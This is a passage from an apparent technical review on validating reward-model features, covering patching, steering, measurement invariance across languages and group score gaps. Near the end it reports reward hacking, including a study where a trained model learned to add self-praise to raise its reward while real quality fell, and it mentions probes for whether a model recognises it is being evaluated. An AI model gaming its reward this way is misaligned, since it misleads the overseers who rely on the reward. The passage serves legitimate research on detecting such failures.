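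*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain differences in reward one pair of answers at a time. A language model compares a higher-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one and proposes behaviours that might account for the gap. The researchers add each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its reward, and remove it from the higher-scoring answer, which should reduce its reward. Requiring both results gives some protection against the bias of single rewrites. If the rewriter also tidies the text and this always adds a point, a behaviour that doesn't affect the reward may pass the first test, but it will fail the second because the reward will rise when the behaviour is removed.

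When GPT-4o proposed the explanations, both edits worked 35–38% of the time across three reward models. After He and colleagues trained smaller language models on the results of such tests, the rate rose to 38–48%. Most explanations still failed, although each described a behaviour that seemed to distinguish the two answers. A researcher who labels a feature by reading the texts that activate it is making the same kind of guess, usually without editing the texts to test it.

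## Experiments that intervene inside the model

Rewriting an answer in a more confident tone can show that the tone raises the reward. But a rewrite changes everything the network computes from the text, so it can't show which internal quantity raised the reward. To find out, researchers change the network's state directly. They set a feature to zero, increase or decrease it, or replace its value with the one from another answer, and then run the remaining layers to compute the reward.

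Intervening on a feature tests whether the reward depends on it, but not whether the feature tracks the concept in its label. Suppose a reward model's final activations contain one number, C, that tracks correctness perfectly and another, N, that tracks confident tone, and the reward head uses only N. Changing N will change the reward even if a researcher has mislabelled it "correctness", while changing C will have no effect. Both the mislabelling and C's lack of effect are easy to miss in ordinary answers, where tone and correctness usually go together. These experiments therefore test how the feature affects the reward, whereas the causal account of validity concerns how correctness affects the feature.

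In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary language model. For each prompt, they traced which sparse features fed a toxicity probe and which fed the model's choice of next word. Removing the features that fed only the probe cut the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Removing those that fed only the next word changed it every time and left the toxicity score at 101.8. A fairly clean split is unsurprising, because the researchers had sorted the features by their estimated influence on each outcome. For truthfulness, removing the features that fed only the probe lowered the score by less than a third and changed the next word in 25% of cases. In a smaller Llama model, the same kind of removal barely changed the truthfulness score.

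### Splitting a reward among the network's parts

Nadaf's library includes both a way to divide up a reward and a way to intervene on it. The division works because a transformer builds its final activations h by addition. Each layer adds the output of an attention block, which brings in information from earlier words, and the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. With a for attention outputs and m for MLP outputs at the final token, a network with 32 layers gives

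h = embedding + a₀ + m₀ + a₁ + m₁ + … + a₃₁ + m₃₁

The reward is w·h + b, so taking the dot product of each term with w splits it exactly:

r = w·embedding + w·a₀ + w·m₀ + … + w·a₃₁ + w·m₃₁ + b

Nadaf calls these terms component attributions. In the formula, w includes the network's last step, which rescales h for each text. In both Skywork and ArmoRM, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs of answers for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness. Nadaf added up the terms layer by layer and found that Skywork reached half of the final gap between two answers about 90% of the way through the network. ArmoRM reached that point earlier, at 64–78% on average.

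An attribution counts only what a component adds directly to the final sum. An early MLP may add little directly but still affect what later layers compute. Activation patching includes those indirect effects. Nadaf's main version runs the network on the preferred answer but replaces one component's output with the output it produced on the rejected answer. The later layers then recompute, and the change in reward measures how much that component mattered.

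Nadaf ranked the 64 attention and MLP blocks by the size of their attribution and by the size of their patching effect. If the two methods agreed, the rank correlations would be close to 1.

| Model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | 0.125 | 0.075 | −0.027 |

On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last MLP had the largest attribution, at 5.60 points, but almost no patching effect. The first MLP had the largest patching effect, at 30.31 points.

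Each correlation comes from a single pair of answers, because patching all 64 components takes about half an hour per pair. Two of the three Skywork correlations are statistically significant across the 64 components, but another pair of answers might not show the same pattern. For ArmoRM, the library also replaces the model's prompt-specific weights with a plain average of its 19 heads, so the attributions don't add up to ArmoRM's real reward.

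### Why the last layers showed no effect

Nadaf attributes the disagreement to redundancy. Parallel paths can compensate for a change to a late MLP, but nothing downstream can repair damage to an early layer. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the sparse features behind a chatbot's personas, reports similar redundancy. Removing one feature rarely changed a behaviour known to be tied to it, because the model recomputed the same information from other words.

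Redundancy can't explain the result for the last MLP, though, because only the rescaling step and the reward head come after it, and neither can compensate for a change in its output. Replacing the MLP's output at the final token should change the reward by about the difference between the two answers' attributions.

A likelier cause is that the library copies values only at the positions both texts have. If the rejected answer is shorter, the final token of the preferred answer keeps its own values, and the head uses only that token. Patching the last MLP then has no effect, however important that MLP is. Patching an early component can still have a large effect, because later attention blocks carry the change forward to the final token. This would produce the pattern Nadaf found, but whether it did depends on the lengths of those particular answers.

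We therefore can't yet conclude that the two rankings are unrelated in reward models. A fairer comparison would use a few hundred pairs of equal length that differ in one detail, such as a date, and would patch every position, including the last. Some disagreement would remain because attribution leaves out indirect effects by definition. Researchers need to intervene on a component to claim that it causes a higher reward.

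### States that no text produces

The size of the largest patching effect is also suspicious. The rewards for Skywork's preferred and rejected helpfulness answers differed by 6.4 points on average, yet replacing the output of one first-layer MLP moved the reward by 30. That output depends heavily on the word at each position, so the patched network was combining the words of one answer with calculations for the words of another, which no real text could make it do.

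Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily patching can push a model's internal state outside its normal range. If the normal states for some class of texts fill a circle of radius 1, combining the horizontal coordinate of one state, (1, 0), with the vertical coordinate of another, (0, 1), gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle at 1.41 from the centre. They prove that if researchers patch enough combinations of states, some will fall outside the normal range unless that range is a box aligned with the coordinates. They also measured this effect for three common methods, including patching with sparse autoencoders.

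An intervention can make a wrong hypothesis look right by putting the model in an abnormal state. Grant and colleagues constructed a small network in which a positive score means class A. Real examples of class A score 0.25 or 0.5 through two internal units, and real examples of class B score 0. When the researchers added the average difference between the classes to a class B state, its score rose to 0.5, as it should if that difference represents class A. But the whole increase came from a third unit that is inactive for every real example of either class. Similarly, if adding a "correctness" direction to a reward model raised the reward, the increase could come from a mechanism that real answers don't activate, in which case it would not show how real answers get their scores.

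Unusual states are harmless if the rest of the network doesn't respond to the difference. For example, moving a reward model's final activations at right angles to w leaves the reward unchanged, apart from the rescaling. Whether a departure is harmless can also depend on the context. Grant and colleagues extended their example so that the same patch produced the intended result in one context and an unrelated third class in another. They recommend reporting how far patched states depart from normal ones and repeating the intervention in different contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) also examines whether a feature has comparable effects across contexts, and cites earlier findings that pushing activations in one direction sometimes has the opposite of the intended effect.

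Nadaf's library includes a check based on this work that measures how far a patched state is from the average of normal states, scaled by their spread, and flags any distance above 2. That cutoff suits a single number, but distances grow with the number of dimensions. With 4,096 normally distributed activations, an ordinary text is typically at a distance of about 64, the square root of 4,096, so the check would flag almost everything. It then labels a flagged patch harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original gap between the answers, so it would label patches to most of the components that matter as harmful. Comparing each patched state's distance with those of held-out real texts would be more useful.

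### Straight lines that follow from algebra

A dose–response test adds a concept's direction to the activations in increasing amounts and plots the reward. Nadaf did this for six concepts, using amounts from −2 to 2. For Skywork, the plots were almost perfectly straight lines, which Nadaf takes as a strong sign that the network represents the concepts as linear directions.

The library adds the direction at the final layer unless the user chooses another. The only calculation left after that, apart from the rescaling, is the dot product with w. If v is a concept's direction, with length 1, then adding α times v changes the reward by

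α(w·v) = α × length of w × cosine between w and v

The result must be a straight line whatever v represents. Its slope divided by the cosine must equal the length of w, which is the same for every concept. The published figures for Skywork fit this closely.

| Concept | Cosine with w | Slope | Slope / cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
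| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

The slopes therefore provide almost no information beyond the cosines. A random direction with a cosine of 0.3 would give a line just as straight and about as steep. In ArmoRM the same ratio varies from 0.05 to 0.10, probably because the cosines again refer to the plain average of its 19 heads.

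The test would be more informative if the researcher added the direction in an early or middle layer, because the result would then depend on the many nonlinear steps that follow. Adding random directions of the same length would show how much the reward changes under an arbitrary disturbance. A clear difference from those random directions would establish that the reward depends on the direction, but not that the direction's label is right.

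### Predicting an intervention from correlations

Interventions are slow, so researchers usually pick features by a discovery score, such as a correlation or a probe coefficient, calculated from how the features vary with some behaviour on ordinary prompts. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved that these scores can't, in general, predict the effect of changing a feature.

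The idea behind the proof can be shown with correctness and tone. Suppose C and N are equal in every answer anyone has collected, and the reward is

r = N + k(C − N)

C − N is always zero on those answers, so every value of k gives the same rewards. But raising C alone by one unit changes the reward by k, which could be large, zero or negative. So k can't be determined from the collected answers, or from more answers of the same kind.

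A real feature rarely has the same value in every text, but networks have so many dimensions that a modest set of prompts leaves most directions unexplored. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most 11. Almost all of a typical steering change, which pushes the activations along one feature's direction, lay outside the range of variation within a group. Instead of guessing, researchers who have the network's weights can calculate the gradient, which gives the effect of a very small change in the feature, including its indirect effects through later layers.

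Guo and colleagues tested this on four ordinary language models, with tasks such as naming a country's capital. For features chosen by a standard importance score, the effect calculated from the gradient was typically only 2.8–4.6% of what a probe's coefficient implied. When the researchers steered other features by small amounts, the gradient's predictions were almost exactly right. In cases where setting features to zero caused a change, the gradient predicted its direction correctly 91–97% of the time, and the probe 17–35%. The probe did worse than chance partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. It also used only the last position in the text, where many of the features were never active.

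They also divide the probe's error exactly into three parts:

- The trend across different prompts may differ from the effect of a small change on any one prompt.
- Other quantities that rise with the feature in ordinary text stay where they are when someone changes the feature alone.
- When someone sets a feature to zero, the size of the change varies between prompts, and it may be largest where the output is most sensitive.

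When steering changes a reward model's final activations, the first and third parts disappear, apart from the rescaling, because the head is linear, but the second part remains. If the reward depends only on tone, and tone correlates at 0.8 with correctness, a line fitted to ordinary answers predicts that raising correctness by one unit will raise the reward by 0.8, when the true effect is zero.

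The gradient is reliable only for modest changes. When Guo and colleagues pushed features to about their highest natural strength, the gradient still nearly always predicted the right direction. At five times that strength, its predictions were wrong by more than half for most features.

### A bigger effect than the whole answer

Researchers can also search for the direction whose value changes the output most when copied from one text to another. In language models, copying one direction learned this way often changes the output more than copying the entire state, a puzzling result that *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) examines. Many people have taken the larger effect as a sign that the direction isolates the concept especially well.

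A reward model makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Copying all the final activations from answer B into the run on answer A gives exactly B's reward, because the head uses nothing else. If Δ is the difference between the two sets of activations, the reward changes by w·Δ. Copying only the part along a direction d, with length 1, changes it by

(w·d)(d·Δ)

These effects add up to w·Δ over any complete set of perpendicular directions. The effect of one direction can therefore exceed the total only if the others have a combined effect of the opposite sign.

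Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional example, which also works with correctness and tone as the dimensions. Suppose B is correct, A is wrong and both have the same tone, so Δ = (1, 0). The head weights both properties equally, so w = (1, 1). Copying either the whole state or correctness alone raises the reward by 1. But copying the direction halfway between Δ and w raises it by 1.21, because this also makes the tone 0.35 more confident, even though the two answers have the same tone. A search for the biggest effect would choose this mixture over correctness.

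The error is worse if the head rewards only tone, so that w = (0, 1). Copying the whole state then has no effect, since the answers have the same tone, but copying only the diagonal direction between correctness and tone raises the reward by 0.5. The value along this direction differs between correct and incorrect answers, and copying it changes the reward, so the direction seems to pass both tests even though correctness has no effect on the reward. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this illusion in language models. It occurs when a direction combines a part that tracks the concept but doesn't affect the output with a part that affects the output but normally doesn't change.

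On a film-review task in six small language models, a standard search for directions in the internal state found some that moved the output 2.0 to 4.8 times as far as copying the whole state did. The usual search objective rewards ever larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the search to match the effect of copying the whole state, which removed most of the excess across 14 models. Reports of a learned direction's effect in a reward model should therefore also give the effect of copying the whole state.

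### Changing one concept without the others

A developer who finds a feature for confident tone may want to weaken it without affecting correctness. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether features allow this. They generated sentences with known values of four concepts (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area) and ran them through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Judged by correlation, the sparse features looked well separated, since most responded to only one concept. Each concept, however, was usually spread over about ten features.

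The researchers then raised the best-matching feature for each concept value, such as "positive" or "science", to five times its highest natural strength. They used probes at the last layer to measure the effect on every concept, then divided the effect on the intended value by the sum of the effects on the values of all the other concepts. This ratio averaged between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and the type of autoencoder. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect, but they are spread over seven to nine other values, so a typical side effect is about half the size of the intended one. A few features were much more selective than average.

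These side effects arose because each feature affected several concepts by itself, not because features interfered with each other. When Mueller and colleagues raised two features together, the result was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. The reward in SARM, Zhang and colleagues' model, is additive by design, so additivity there is not evidence that its features are selective.

The side effects may not be the same size with gentler changes, since five times the natural maximum is far outside the normal range. The sentences also came from a simple grammar. The comparison is still worth making for any reward feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) proposes a similar ratio for artificial networks, where the true features are known. It divides the drop in the target after removing its matched feature by the average change in everything else. A ratio near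 1 would mean that removing the feature did general damage. The same paper describes an error that made a feature appear to have no effect. An early version of its code always pushed features upwards, including one that pointed the opposite way from its concept, and a later step in the network cut the result off at exactly zero.

### Removing unwanted features from a reward model

Fein and colleagues removed biases such as a preference for length from the final activations of reward models. They averaged the activations of texts with the unwanted property, subtracted the average for texts without it, and scaled the result to a direction p of length 1. They then subtracted each answer's component along p before the reward head. At full strength the new reward is

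w·(h − (p·h)p) + b = (w − (w·p)p)·h + b

The right-hand side shows that this is the same as leaving h alone and changing the head's weights. Removing one concept can therefore also weaken the effect of other concepts on the reward. Suppose w points exactly along correctness, and the directions for correctness and tone have a cosine of 0.7, which is within the range Klein found for opinions of service and food. After tone is removed, an increase in correctness raises the reward by only 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, times as much as before.

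In *SteerRM* (2026), Sun, Yu and colleagues suppressed sparse features for formatting, most of them in early layers. Across six reward models, this raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more elaborate presentation, with little or no loss of overall accuracy. They report that suppressing activations directly does more damage, because the network mixes formatting with other information.

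The gain is good evidence that the rewards depended on those features and that this dependence caused errors. It is weaker evidence that the features represent formatting. The elaborate answers in RM-Bench are both longer and more heavily formatted, so suppressing a feature for length could also have raised the score. Comparing answers that have the same number of words but different formatting would separate the effects of length and formatting.

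### Cleaning the training data with features

Researchers can also use features to edit a reward model's training data. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained two reward models on about 102,000 comparisons between answers, mostly about safety, and trained a sparse autoencoder on their activations. They kept 32 features that differed strongly between preferred and rejected answers and that GPT-4o rated as clearly related to safety. They used these features to score each comparison by how much safer the preferred answer looked than the rejected one. A low score suggested that the raters had made a mistake or chosen the less safe answer. Shi and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring comparisons and trained new reward models on the rest.

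| Training data | Safety accuracy, smaller model | Safety accuracy, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 92.30 | 94.86 |
| 4% removed at random | 92.97 | 94.32 |
| 4% with the lowest scores removed | 94.20 | 96.46 |

These are accuracies on the safety questions in RewardBench. Removing more than 4% of the data didn't improve them further. But at every fraction from 2% to 10%, deleting by feature score gave higher accuracy than any random deletion for the same model, so the advantage is probably real. Its size is uncertain, because with an autoencoder not tuned on safety data, the smaller model's accuracy was 90.27 after removing 4% of the data and 93.51 after removing 8%, a difference larger than most of the gains in the table.

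The experiment shows that the features help identify which comparisons to delete, but it is less clear whether they track safety. If they mainly detected refusals, deleting the comparisons in which raters preferred an answer that didn't refuse would still help the reward model on questions where refusing is right. Measuring its accuracy on harmless requests that sound dangerous would help to show whether the features track safety or refusals, because a reward model that had only learned to favour refusals would do worse on them.

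## Comparisons across groups, languages and stages of training

A developer might validate a correctness feature on English answers from one chatbot, then apply it to answers in Swahili or use it to train the next chatbot. The original evidence applies to the new answers only if the feature has the same relation to correctness in them, a property called measurement invariance.

### What has to stay the same

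Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, states the standard definition. A score x is invariant with respect to a grouping variable v, such as language, if

F(x | ξ, v) = F(x | ξ)

where ξ is the construct and F is the distribution of the score. Once you know how correct an answer is, learning its language should tell you nothing more about its score. Answers in one language may still be more correct on average than answers in another. The definition only rules out different treatment of equally correct answers.

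For a feature that depends on correctness in a straight line, the model is

x = τ + λξ + ε

The intercept τ is the average score of answers with zero correctness. The loading λ is the rise in score for each unit of correctness, and ε is error. Psychologists compare groups in four steps, each adding a requirement.

| Level | What must match across groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
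| Configural | Which scores depend on which constructs | Only the general structure |
| Metric | The loadings λ as well | Differences between answers |
| Strong, or scalar | The intercepts τ as well | Group averages |
| Strict | The error variances as well | Chances of passing a threshold |

The last step matters whenever someone sets a cut-off. Suppose a developer releases only answers that score at least 1. With τ = 0, λ = 1 and normally distributed error, an answer with a correctness of 0.7 passes 7% of the time if the error has a standard deviation of 0.2, and 31% of the time if it is 0.6. Meredith considered strict invariance essential for tests used in hiring or admissions, because without it equally qualified applicants could have different chances of being selected.

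A frozen reward model applies the same calculation to every text, but invariance can still fail if the texts differ in something other than the intended concept. In the mixture C + 0.6N, C is correctness and N is confident tone. If answers in one language sound one unit more confident at every level of correctness, they score 0.6 higher, which is a difference in intercepts. If confidence rises with correctness in one language but not in the other, the loadings differ. Meredith argued that most apparent bias in tests probably arises this way, from group differences in something the test was not meant to measure.

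Researchers can't avoid the problem by pooling the groups. Meredith analysed 12 cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men. Fitting both sexes together well required a fourth factor, which was hard to interpret without knowing that it represented the difference between the sexes. Likewise, a feature learned from answers in several languages might represent which language an answer is in.

### An example with two languages

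Suppose a correctness feature has τ = 0 and λ = 1 in language 1 but τ = 0.5 and λ = 0.6 in language 2. Leaving error aside, it gives these scores:

| Correctness | Score in language 1 | Score in language 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 |

In language 2, poor answers score too high and excellent ones too low. If a developer blocks answers that score below 0.8, an answer needs a correctness of 0.8 to pass in language 1 but only 0.5 in language 2.

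The usual tests of reward models would miss this, because they count how often the better of two answers scores higher. Within each language, the more correct answer still always scores higher. Comparing two answers cancels the intercept, and the smaller loading narrows the gap without reversing it. If the scores also had error, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both languages, accuracy on pairs one unit apart would be 99% in language 1 and 92% in language 2, where the loading is smaller. But a noisier feature with the correct loading could produce the same drop.

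The fault does more damage when the reward includes another feature. Suppose the developer adds a feature for confident tone, with a weight of 1 in both languages. Answer A is better by 1 in correctness, and answer B is better by 0.8 in tone. In language 1, A wins by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 points. In language 2, A loses by 0.2 points, because its advantage in correctness is worth only 0.6. A chatbot trained on this reward would learn to sacrifice some accuracy for confidence in language 2, even though the correctness feature ranks the two answers properly in both languages. To find the fault, a researcher would have to compare total rewards in each language on pairs of answers where correctness and tone conflict.

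### Why one score is not enough

Suppose the feature's scores have a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 1.2 in language 1, and a mean of 1.1 and a variance of 0.56 in language 2, with an error variance of 0.2 in both. The loadings and intercepts from the example would explain these figures if correctness had a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 in each language. But the figures would be the same if the feature worked identically in both languages, with τ = 0 and λ = 1, and correctness in language 2 had a mean of 1.1 and a variance of 0.36. If all the distributions are normal, no amount of data on this one score can distinguish the two explanations.

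Padgett (2026), in *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing*, makes the same point by counting unknowns. Even without an intercept, the model has four in each group: the loading, the error variance, and the mean and variance of the construct. A single normally distributed score provides only a mean and a variance from which to estimate them.

Padgett's workaround is for survey questions with ordered answer categories. It assumes the boundaries between categories are the same in every group, and penalizes differences between groups so that only those the data strongly support remain. The researcher then varies the penalty to see which differences persist. On a question about happiness, Indonesia stood out from the other countries under a wide range of penalties. But Padgett acknowledges that the method can't show whether Indonesians are happier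 or just tend to choose higher answers, and advises against using it when several questions are available.

Reward-model researchers can translate an answer and have bilingual experts check that the translation is equally correct, so that a difference in score can't come from a difference in correctness. This kind of matching is harder to arrange when measuring people. Repeating it with poor, middling and excellent answers would show how the feature's score varies with correctness in each language. The other option is to add indicators, such as fact-checkers' verdicts and automatic tests, but researchers then need reason to believe that at least one of them works the same way in both languages, since otherwise there is no common scale.

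### How tests for differential item functioning work

Examiners face this problem with individual exam questions, which they call items. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if pupils of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. For a reward model, the answers it scores correspond to the pupils, and the features and outside checks correspond to the items.

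DIF is uniform when an item favours one group at every level of ability, and non-uniform when the size or direction of the advantage depends on ability, as in the example with two languages. Padgett's happiness question showed both kinds. The curve relating happiness to the answer was shifted in Indonesia and flatter in India, where the question therefore separated happy from unhappy people less well.

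A common test for DIF fits the statistical model twice, once with an item's parameters forced to be equal in both groups and once with them free to differ. If the second version fits much better, the item shows DIF. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) applied this test to a seven-item survey about AI agents that act for people in online dating. Between the two language versions, the test flagged two items, both about being on the receiving end of such an agent. Letting those items differ between languages hardly changed the main results. The two items behind the main finding worked the same way for men and women, which is evidence that the gap between their answers reflected a difference in attitude.

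These tests need an estimate of ability that the suspect items have not distorted. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, get one from anchor items, which they assume to be stable. Their test-takers were about 100 ordinary language models, and their items were maths problems in 11 languages and multiple-choice questions in seven. In the simplest model they used, the chance that a language model with ability θ solves an item of difficulty b is

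P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

The study estimated each item's difficulty separately in each language. The quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages served as anchors. The study used these anchors to align each language's scale with the English one, then tested whether each remaining item was still harder or easier than in English.

On average, 48.3% of the maths problems and 31.8% of the multiple-choice questions shifted significantly in difficulty, although they were translations of the same questions. The highest rate was 69%, for the multiple-choice questions in Swahili. The maths problems shifted by an average of 1.14 on the difficulty scale, enough to raise an even chance of success to 76% or lower it to 24%. A researcher who translates a validation set therefore can't assume that its items will keep their difficulty.

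Some of the statistical models Dhar and colleagues fitted also estimate each item's discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Discrimination is the counterpart of a loading. For the maths problems, they measured agreement between the languages' rankings on a scale where 1 is perfect and unrelated rankings would give about 0.09. Agreement was 0.53 for difficulty and only 0.19 for discrimination. Within each language, estimates from separate halves of the language models agreed well, so noise probably isn't the main reason the rankings differed between languages. If reward features behave similarly, their loadings, which determine how correctness trades off against tone, may be less stable across languages than their intercepts.

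Anchors cannot reveal a bias that they share with the item or feature being tested. If translation made every question equally confusing, the method would attribute the whole drop in scores to lower ability among people tested in that language and find no DIF. Similarly, if a reward feature and the raters used as its anchors both scored confident answers too high in a new language, the feature would appear invariant.

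### How much invariance is enough

Researchers disagree about whether comparisons between countries require strict invariance. Wu, Li and Zumbo call it a necessary condition for comparing a construct between groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, is based on a survey index of "emancipative values" and summarises a dispute over that index. Christian Welzel, who created the index, rejects the requirement of strict invariance. Sokolov found that the index is not invariant across countries, except for the part about pro-choice attitudes. Others have shown that ignoring violations of invariance can distort conclusions.

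How much invariance a reward feature needs depends on how the developer uses the score. Ranking answers to the same prompt by one feature requires only that more correct answers score higher. Adding several features together also requires loadings that keep the same proportions in every group, and a fixed safety threshold requires equal intercepts and error variances as well. Partial invariance, where only a few indicators differ between groups, can be enough if allowing for those differences barely changes the results, as in the dating survey. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, likewise treated full or partial invariance as a basis for a common scale when they compared mood ratings from Minnesota and China.

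### Score gaps between groups

In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested eight reward models, including ArmoRM, for group differences. They took 2,000 research papers from each of eight academic fields, such as physics and economics. Each prompt was a request to write an abstract for a paper with a given title, and the answer was the paper's published abstract. Song and colleagues treat the fields as demographic groups because the fields correspond to occupations, so the study does not directly test for differences by sex, age or ethnicity.

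In every reward model, average scores differed significantly between at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields. The published statistics imply that field accounted for 3% to 18% of the variation in abstracts' scores, depending on the model. Song and colleagues conclude that all eight models are unfair to some groups.

That conclusion requires the abstracts in every field to be equally good. Song and colleagues assume this because experts wrote them all, but experts in one field may write clearer abstracts than experts in another. The average score in a group is

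average score = τ + λ × average correctness

with quality taking the place of correctness here. A gap can therefore come from the intercept, the loading or a real difference in quality. Equal averages would prove little either. In the example with two languages, answers with an average correctness of 1.25 would average 1.25 in both, and the difference in loadings would be invisible.

Training a reward model doesn't fix how high the scores for one prompt are compared with those for another. Abstracts from different fields answer different prompts, so part of the gap between fields may be arbitrary. Such a gap would do little harm when the model ranks answers to one prompt, but it would matter if a developer applied the same threshold to all prompts.

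Song and colleagues also report that the two reward models ranked highest on RewardBench were the fairest. They measured fairness by dividing the largest gap between two fields by the model's average score. But a reward has no natural zero, so adding a constant to every score would change this percentage without changing any gap. One model scored −112% because its average reward was negative. Comparing the differences between groups with the variation within groups doesn't depend on the zero point, and by that measure Nemotron, the top-ranked model, had the second-largest differences of the eight.

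Most of the reward models favoured the same fields. The abstracts may really differ in quality, or the models may have learned similar biases from similar data. To separate these explanations, researchers could insert a comparable error into abstracts from each field and measure how far the score falls. The original abstracts wouldn't need to be equally good, but experts would have to agree that the errors were equally serious. A smaller fall in economics than in physics would suggest a smaller loading in economics.

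### When the wording changes the probe

The groups compared so far were sets of texts scored with one fixed feature. When researchers extract a concept's direction from contrasting texts, they also choose how to word those texts, and different wording may produce a different feature.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much a probe's direction depends on the prompts used to build it. The probes were meant to detect whether an ordinary language model recognises that it is being evaluated. Each probe's direction is the average activation on prompts that announce a test minus the average on prompts that resemble normal use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of framing and built directions from all 36 pairings, using the same task texts throughout. Two directions built with the same framings from separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995,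 while directions built with different framings had an average cosine of 0.37.

The choice also determined whether probe scores rose or fell with model size. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between size and probe score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 of the 36 combinations and negative for 15. Two earlier studies had reported opposite trends with size, and both results lie within this range. Consistent differences between the four models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores.

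More test items would barely help, because different wordings ranked the models differently. Noël calculated how reliable the scores are for comparing models, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one wording and one sample of items, reliability was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it to 0.021, and unlimited wordings to 0.54. These estimates come from only four models and a deliberately varied set of wordings, and the exact figures differed in two other model families. The low cosine between wordings is better established, since Noël measured it in ten models from four families.

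The directions that Nadaf extracted from reward models, such as those for confidence and hedging, also came from contrasting texts. A researcher who labels such a direction "correctness" should rebuild it from several independently written sets of contrasting texts. If the new directions give different results for which answers are correct, the label applies to only one set of texts.

### Tests made for people

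A feature validated on answers that people wrote may fail on answers from chatbots. A similar problem has appeared when language models take tests made for humans. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) examines a personality item on which respondents rate their inventiveness. In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so open-mindedness explained 36% of the variance in their answers. Across 100 runs of the questionnaire on GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, which corresponds to about 6%.

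The comparison is rough, because it treats 100 runs of one model as 100 individuals. The researchers also had to drop 18 items on which GPT-4 never varied its answer. Still, the result is a good reason not to read GPT-4's score on this item as a measure of open-mindedness. The item might be a poor one for language models, or open-mindedness might not be a meaningful trait for them.

Sühr and colleagues also explain why similar averages are weak evidence that a test transfers. Human averages on these questionnaires are often near the middle of the five-point scale, and many items are worded in reverse. A model that answers "4" to everything scores 4 on ordinary items and 2 on reversed ones, so its average is 3, close to a human's. Similarly, a correctness feature could give human and chatbot answers the same average score while responding to accuracy in one set and to fluent prose in the other.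 Fact-checkers would have to grade answers from both sources to detect this.

### Training against a feature

Meredith notes that a measure can be invariant across one grouping variable but not another. A feature that works equally well in ten languages may therefore still work less well at the end of a training run than at the start, once the chatbot has learned to raise the feature's score.

Even selecting among existing answers by their score breaks strong invariance. Meredith proved that if strong invariance holds for groups selected on some variable, that variable can't correlate with the part of the scores that the common factors leave unexplained. The score itself does correlate with that part, because high scores are partly due to high error. Suppose the score is x = ξ + ε, where correctness ξ has a variance of 1, the error ε has a variance of 0.25, and both are independent and normal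 with a mean of zero. Answers that score 2.5 then have an average correctness of 2.0 and an average error of 0.5. In the whole population, answers with a correctness of 2.0 score 2.0 on average, half a point lower than the selected answers.

In that example, correctness still rises with the score, but more slowly. Training can do worse than selection, because the chatbot can write kinds of answers that were rare or missing in the validation data. For example, if nearly all the answers used to validate the score C + 0.6N had the same tone, the score would have tracked correctness almost perfectly. A chatbot trained on the same score can then raise it by learning to sound more confident, without becoming more accurate.

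Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set up this situation on purpose. They used language models as judges, not a reward model. One judge graded each answer against a rubric, and the other checked for a planted irrelevant property, such as praise of the answer by its own author. The reward was

rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the property was present, otherwise 0)

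The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on this reward with four properties and two sets of tasks, one about following instructions and one about health. In six of the eight runs, the reward kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell. They suggest that in the other two runs the property was too rare at first for the model to learn that it increased the reward.

The damage also appeared on a separate health test. The model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training on the rubric score alone, and 36.1 after training on a reward that also favoured self-praise.

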